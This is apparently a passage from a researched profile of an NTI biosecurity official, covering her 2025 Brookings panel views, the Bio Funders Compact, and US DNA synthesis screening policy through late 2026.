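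In the endorsement, her clearest public statement from that period, Severance called the bill a "critical opportunity" to build biosecurity into the American biotechnology industry. The bill would require DNA manufacturers to screen orders and customers, create a federal center for testing biosecurity tools, and strengthen oversight of dual-use research. She did not mention AI, but mandatory screening would put into law the kind of control the 2023 report had recommended at the point where digital designs become physical material.

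Analysts cited in Teran's spring scan noted that the bill relies on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences. AI makes this weakness more serious because an AI tool could design a sequence that does the same thing as a listed one but looks different, and the comparison might miss it.

Also in February, NTI | bio hosted a roundtable at the Munich Security Conference on modernizing the Biological Weapons Convention. According to NTI's account, which does not name Severance, participants discussed proposals to use AI to verify whether countries are complying.

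The new vice president, Jake Jordan, is a chemical engineer who had worked at NTI from 2018 to 2020, overlapping with Severance. NTI credits him with launching its Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative, an effort to find ways to prevent accidents and misuse as biotechnology advances. He later advised two US government research agencies, one for defense and one for health, and supported Operation Warp Speed, the federal COVID-19 vaccine program. Severance continued as deputy vice president under him.

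Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the Army, succeeded Ernest Moniz as NTI's chief executive on November 17, 2025. She cited the rapid advances in AI and the life sciences when welcoming Jordan. NTI's board has also elected Ray Rothrock, a business and technology executive, to succeed Nunn as chair.

In November 2026, NTI listed six projects on Severance's staff page. Two of them, the Forum and the broader Reducing AIxBio Risks project, are specifically about AI. The others are Jordan's former initiative, the Biosecurity Dialogues, the GHS Index and the Africa Health Security Index, a newer assessment of epidemic preparedness and biosecurity across the continent. NTI does not specify her role in any of them. The African index continues work that Severance had been involved in since the 2019 meeting in Addis Ababa. In October, NTI brought together African diplomats, US officials and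 funders to discuss how the index's data could guide spending as funding changes.

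## Severance's public arguments on biosecurity and AI

Severance set out her views most fully in 2025, on a panel about preventing pandemics and in an article about getting policymakers to act on biological risks. The panel took place on April 30 at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The article, written for NTI, came out between the Munich exercise in February and the AIxBio Global Forum's statement in July, which Severance mentioned as a future plan.

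The other panelists were Rocco Casagrande, a managing director at Deloitte Consulting and former UN weapons inspector in Iraq, and Sella Nevo, who directs a center at the research organization RAND. Gerald Epstein, also of RAND, moderated. Brookings' *Building Resilience* (2025), the record of the discussion, is an automated transcript with minimal review and contains obvious mistakes. At one point Casagrande appears to say that he "disagreed" with the other two speakers, then supports what they said. The wording is therefore approximate, and the figures below are given as spoken.

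### One system for every kind of outbreak

Epstein asked whether it makes sense to plan for natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks together, as US strategy has done since 2018. Severance thought it did, because most of the work is the same whatever the cause. Surveillance that can spot an infection crossing from animals to people should also be able to spot the unusual patterns left by an accident or attack. She made an exception for a few tasks, such as gathering intelligence and working out who was responsible.

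She also argued that a country building more laboratories to detect outbreaks has to expand its biosafety and biosecurity at the same time, because the new laboratories create more places where a pathogen could escape or be stolen. In her view, oversight of dual-use research also has to keep up with the research.

Casagrande agreed about the response to an outbreak but thought prevention needed separate investment for each cause. Studying human error in laboratories helps only with accidents, and studying which animal viruses are evolving toward infecting humans helps only with natural outbreaks. Nevo gave similar examples, such as protecting wild habitats from encroachment. Casagrande still saw some overlap, since checks on laboratory staff can reveal both carelessness and bad intentions.

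These views are compatible, but Casagrande's point matters for budgets because a government could pay for surveillance, call it pandemic preparedness and do little to prevent accidents. He said the United States had spent well under $1 million on experimental biosafety research in 20 years. Such research can be cheap because the main expense is the time laboratory workers spend repeating tedious tasks and counting rare mistakes. Severance agreed that biosafety was underfunded. Citing the GHS Index, she said that only 17 of 195 countries scored above 60 out of 100 for biosafety and that 178 scored below 50 for biosecurity.

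She also warned against preparing only for the last crisis. After the 2001 anthrax letters, she said, people thought of bioterrorism as anthrax or botulinum toxin, and after the 2009 swine flu the plans were all about influenza. She meant her lesson from COVID-19 to apply to any pathogen. In her view, some school closures had lasted too long and had not necessarily matched the local risk, which cost the authorities public trust. She wanted local leaders to have better data and agreed thresholds for decisions such as reopening schools, which would make restrictions easier to defend. However, a town that reopens too early can spread infection to its neighbors.

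### The case for more money

Severance wanted the United States to spend more on preparedness at home and abroad. She said the 2021 index showed that 155 countries had not set aside national money for health security outside emergencies in the previous three years. Her main example of a good investment was the Pandemic Fund, which gives countries grants to improve their preparedness. Its first two rounds provided $885 million to 75 countries and, she said, brought in another $6 billion from international lenders and donors and from the countries themselves.

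That is about $6.80 in co-financing for every dollar of grants. Severance called the fund a "force multiplier", but the ratio doesn't show that the grants caused the other spending, because governments and lenders may have counted money they already planned to spend. If half of the $6 billion would have come anyway, each grant dollar brought in about $3.40. A better test would compare countries that won grants with similar countries that applied and were turned down.

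Nevo made a broader case for spending. He estimated that COVID-19 did more than $60 trillion in damage and said that spending $90 billion a year on prevention would probably be worth it, even if such pandemics came only once every century or two. One every 200 years would cause an average loss of $300 billion a year, so the $90 billion would pay for itself if it prevented 30% of the damage. This is a good argument for spending more, but it doesn't show which programs work.

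### China and shared standards

Severance said that competition with China on AI and biotechnology must not become "a race to the bottom on safety and security". She wanted the United States to work with other countries, including China, on standards for preventing accidents and misuse. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, had taken a similar position. One reason for shared standards is that a biological catastrophe abroad could also devastate the United States and its allies. Another is that a careful American company is less likely to lose business to a careless competitor if both have to meet the same standard.

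She also wanted more resources and political support for the US AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to evaluate AI models, and more research on safeguards for biological AI tools. She said industry, universities and security experts should develop the safeguards together so that people would be likely to adopt them.

Casagrande worried that while leading AI companies were spending heavily on safety, nothing stopped a competitor from skipping that expense and selling a model that was nearly as capable. He suggested that the US government do business only with AI companies that could show their models were relatively safe. This would help enforce the standards Severance wanted, but only among companies that care about US government contracts. It would have little effect on a foreign developer that lets anyone download its model.

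Cooperation with China has since become a little more likely, though agreement on a standard is still a long way off. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would start talking about AI safety, including misuse by terrorists. Wormuth, NTI's chief executive, wrote that biosecurity should be high on the agenda.

### AI and the stages of an attack

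When asked about misinformation, Severance said it was not her area of expertise, but she described an idea about AI that she had heard elsewhere. Discussions usually focus on whether AI could help someone produce a biological weapon. It might also help earlier, when a person is forming the idea and deciding to act, or later, when they are planning to use the weapon or spreading disinformation to avoid being caught. The person could be stopped at any of these stages.

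This is useful because controls on laboratories and materials can miss an attacker's early intentions. But it only identifies where AI might help, not how much. Severance also said she didn't know how to deal with disinformation. Casagrande thought AI could help identify and counter it if people could agree on what was true, which he expected to be very difficult.

Nevo thought one reason there had never been a successful large-scale biological attack was that few people had the skills, and groups that wanted to carry one out struggled to recruit them. AI could make those skills available to many more people. He cited a SecureBio test in which the latest models beat expert virologists, but cautioned that a written test is not the same as real work. Early uplift studies have since had mixed results, which supports his caution.

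He proposed testing models before release and controlling access to dangerous ones or adding other safeguards. He noted that this is difficult because most biological AI models are open source. Testing can still inform the decision to release a model, but a developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

Both men also thought AI could improve safety. Nevo wanted it to help screen DNA orders and find new pathogens in wastewater. Casagrande said a tool that predicts how proteins fold might narrow 100 candidate designs to five, which would cut laboratory work and opportunities for accidents by 95 percent. Severance said they had covered the subject and added only that the world needed common standards, which NTI was working on through the Forum.

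### Working through research funders

A government can attach safety conditions to the research it funds, but those conditions don't apply to privately funded work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) estimated that the federal government funds about 75% of US life science research. Severance argued that private funders could attach safety conditions to their funding too.

Funders can also act earlier than journals, because they can ask for changes before the work begins. Casagrande pointed out that by the time a journal reviews a risky paper, the experiment is over and the researchers may have described it at several conferences. Severance agreed and added that scientists often post papers online before any journal has reviewed them.

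NTI and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds research on vaccines and other defenses against epidemics, launched the Bio Funders Compact in Sydney in June 2024. Many funders did not carry out rigorous biosecurity reviews, and there was no agreed way to do one, according to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024). Signatories promise to:

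- review the biosecurity and biosafety of proposals before funding them;
- check afterward whether researchers are following good practice;
- write a plan for carrying out the pledge;
- put a person or team in charge of it;
- share good practice with other funders.

The Compact, published by NTI, also suggests optional measures for signatories, such as laboratory inspections and contract clauses that let a funder suspend a grant after a serious violation.

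In January 2026, NTI added a method for the first of these promises. Severance contributed to the *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks*, which has three steps. First, the funder asks whether a proposal involves a pathogen that could cause an epidemic, a change that could make a biological agent capable of large-scale harm, or an agent whose risk is unknown. If it involves none of these, the usual safety and ethics checks are enough.

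If any answer is yes, the funder moves to a detailed assessment of how bad the harm could be and how likely it is, including the type of laboratory and the institution's record. The funder also considers whether a safer experiment could answer the question, or whether the same money could produce the same health benefit in another way. Research that could cause widespread harm should go ahead only if:

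- the researchers show they will do it safely, securely and responsibly;
- they have minimized the remaining risk;
- they expect substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan to share them fairly around the world;
- no safer research could achieve the same public health goal.

A funder that took the guidance's third condition literally would turn down much basic research on viruses, because that research often has no clear near-term benefit.

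In the last step, the funder looks at what protections the project needs. For example, researchers should have a plan for handling sensitive results before publication, and for pausing work and telling the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous.

The guidance doesn't cover AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products. NTI promised a separate framework for that, but the gap leaves funders without a method for the area that worries NTI most. The guidance also isn't a formal endorsement by every signatory.

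The Compact's larger limit is that it is voluntary. A funder that breaks its promise risks embarrassment but no penalty, and a researcher it turns down can apply elsewhere. The first funders to join NTI were CEPI, Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund. All three already had an interest in preventing epidemics, so their support is weak evidence that less interested funders will join. Severance told the Brookings audience that she wouldn't pretend the Compact was "the entire solution".

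The federal government has since adopted a stricter policy, dated July 20, 2026, that bars federal funding for research it classifies as dangerous gain-of-function work, meaning experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger abilities. Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, describes certification, monitoring and enforcement requirements that the Compact doesn't have.

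### DNA synthesis screening

When a scientist orders a piece of DNA, the manufacturer's screening software looks for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and the company checks who the customer is. Vaccine researchers need some of the same material, so a match doesn't mean the customer is dangerous, and staff may have to investigate before filling the order.

Companies began screening without being legally required to. Scientists had shown in 2002 that they could make poliovirus chemically, and private groups were developing screening software by the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026).

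NTI worked with industry on a free, open-source program called the Common Mechanism, which IBBIS now provides. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists two other free tools, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano. In her 2025 article, Severance argued that effective free software makes regulation easier to justify because it reduces the burden on companies. Free software does reduce that burden, but companies also have to pay people to verify customers and investigate suspicious orders.

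When Severance spoke at Brookings, US policy on screening synthetic DNA orders depended on research funding. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed its screening rules. Severance said it was unclear who would enforce this, especially after the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. She asked Congress to make screening a clearer requirement.

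She also praised the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which members of the House had introduced two days earlier. The bill would not create the requirement she wanted. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes it as supporting voluntary standards "without regulation". Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would research screening and bring companies and public bodies together to inform the standards. Severance seems to have seen the bill as a first step, because she said Congress would still need to take further action.

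### Persuading officials

In her article, Severance discussed how to win support for measures like these from officials who are not biologists. She recommended plain language that connects a gap in regulation to the safety of officials' own families and constituents. She opposed scare tactics and said officials should also understand that too much regulation could mean losing the benefits of biotechnology.

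She thought tabletop exercises worked well because people absorb stories more easily than technical briefings and can ask experts questions as the story unfolds. Simulated news broadcasts make the crisis feel real and motivate participants to prevent it. This approach is in some tension with avoiding scare tactics, given that the 2025 Munich scenario ended with 60 million deaths.

Her third suggestion was to develop safeguards with industry. If companies already screen orders and can show that the tools work, it is harder to argue that a screening law would block progress. This approach has had some success. Many of the largest DNA suppliers now screen voluntarily, and major American ones have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. The risk is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins,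 2026) lists this among the challenges facing US screening policy.

Finally, Severance wanted scientists, companies and security experts to give officials the same message. Officials could then be more confident that they weren't accidentally working against one of those groups. She planned to use the Forum for this, and its July 2025 statement was the result. A shared message is useful when the experts agree, but it can also hide disagreements that officials need to know about, such as how strict a rule should be.

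### Where the measures stand in December 2026

The Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, a few weeks after the Brookings panel. NTI | bio moved its support to the new center, which is part of NIST. NTI's *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology*, written after a panel that September, asks Congress to give the center at least $8 million a year to develop standards and guardrails for AI-enabled biology.

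On May 5, 2025, five days after Severance complained that responsibility was unclear, President Trump ordered the 2024 screening framework revised or replaced within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking the White House, in a letter, whether there was a new version.

The White House finally issued a new DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. Severance and Jake Jordan, the head of NTI | bio, assessed it a week later in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use NIST-verified software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. They must also check who their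 customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The new policy addresses much of Severance's 2025 complaint about accountability. NIST will set the standards and test the screening systems, so suppliers' own assurances will no longer be enough. A benchtop machine may run a job only if a verified screening system has authorized it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

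But the policy still doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Severance and Jordan pointed out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, that a future administration could revise the policy, and that NIST's work depends on available funding.

Other specialists had similar views. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University as calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States and said vaccines and hospital preparedness also needed more money because screening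 was just one of many tools.

Hopkins argues that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to the US market, even without an international agreement. This would achieve part of what Severance wanted from shared standards sooner, but it would do little about suppliers that don't sell to Americans.

Congress has moved more slowly. The House passed the voluntary standards bill and sent it to the Senate in July 2026, according to BillTrack50. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee. Mandatory screening would require a different bill. The main candidates are the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in the Senate, which Severance endorsed in February, and H.R. 10197 in the House. Neither had become law by mid-November.

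Severance and Jordan want Congress to combine those two bills and cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to US or foreign customers, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test screening systems, including against AI-designed sequences, which would address a weakness analysts found in the Senate bill.

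This goes further than NTI | bio's September 2025 request for a purchasing requirement on federally funded researchers. The wider demand also has support outside NTI. In June 2026, Wormuth and the other signatories of GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* urged Congress to act that session. By November, Severance and Jordan were aiming for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.
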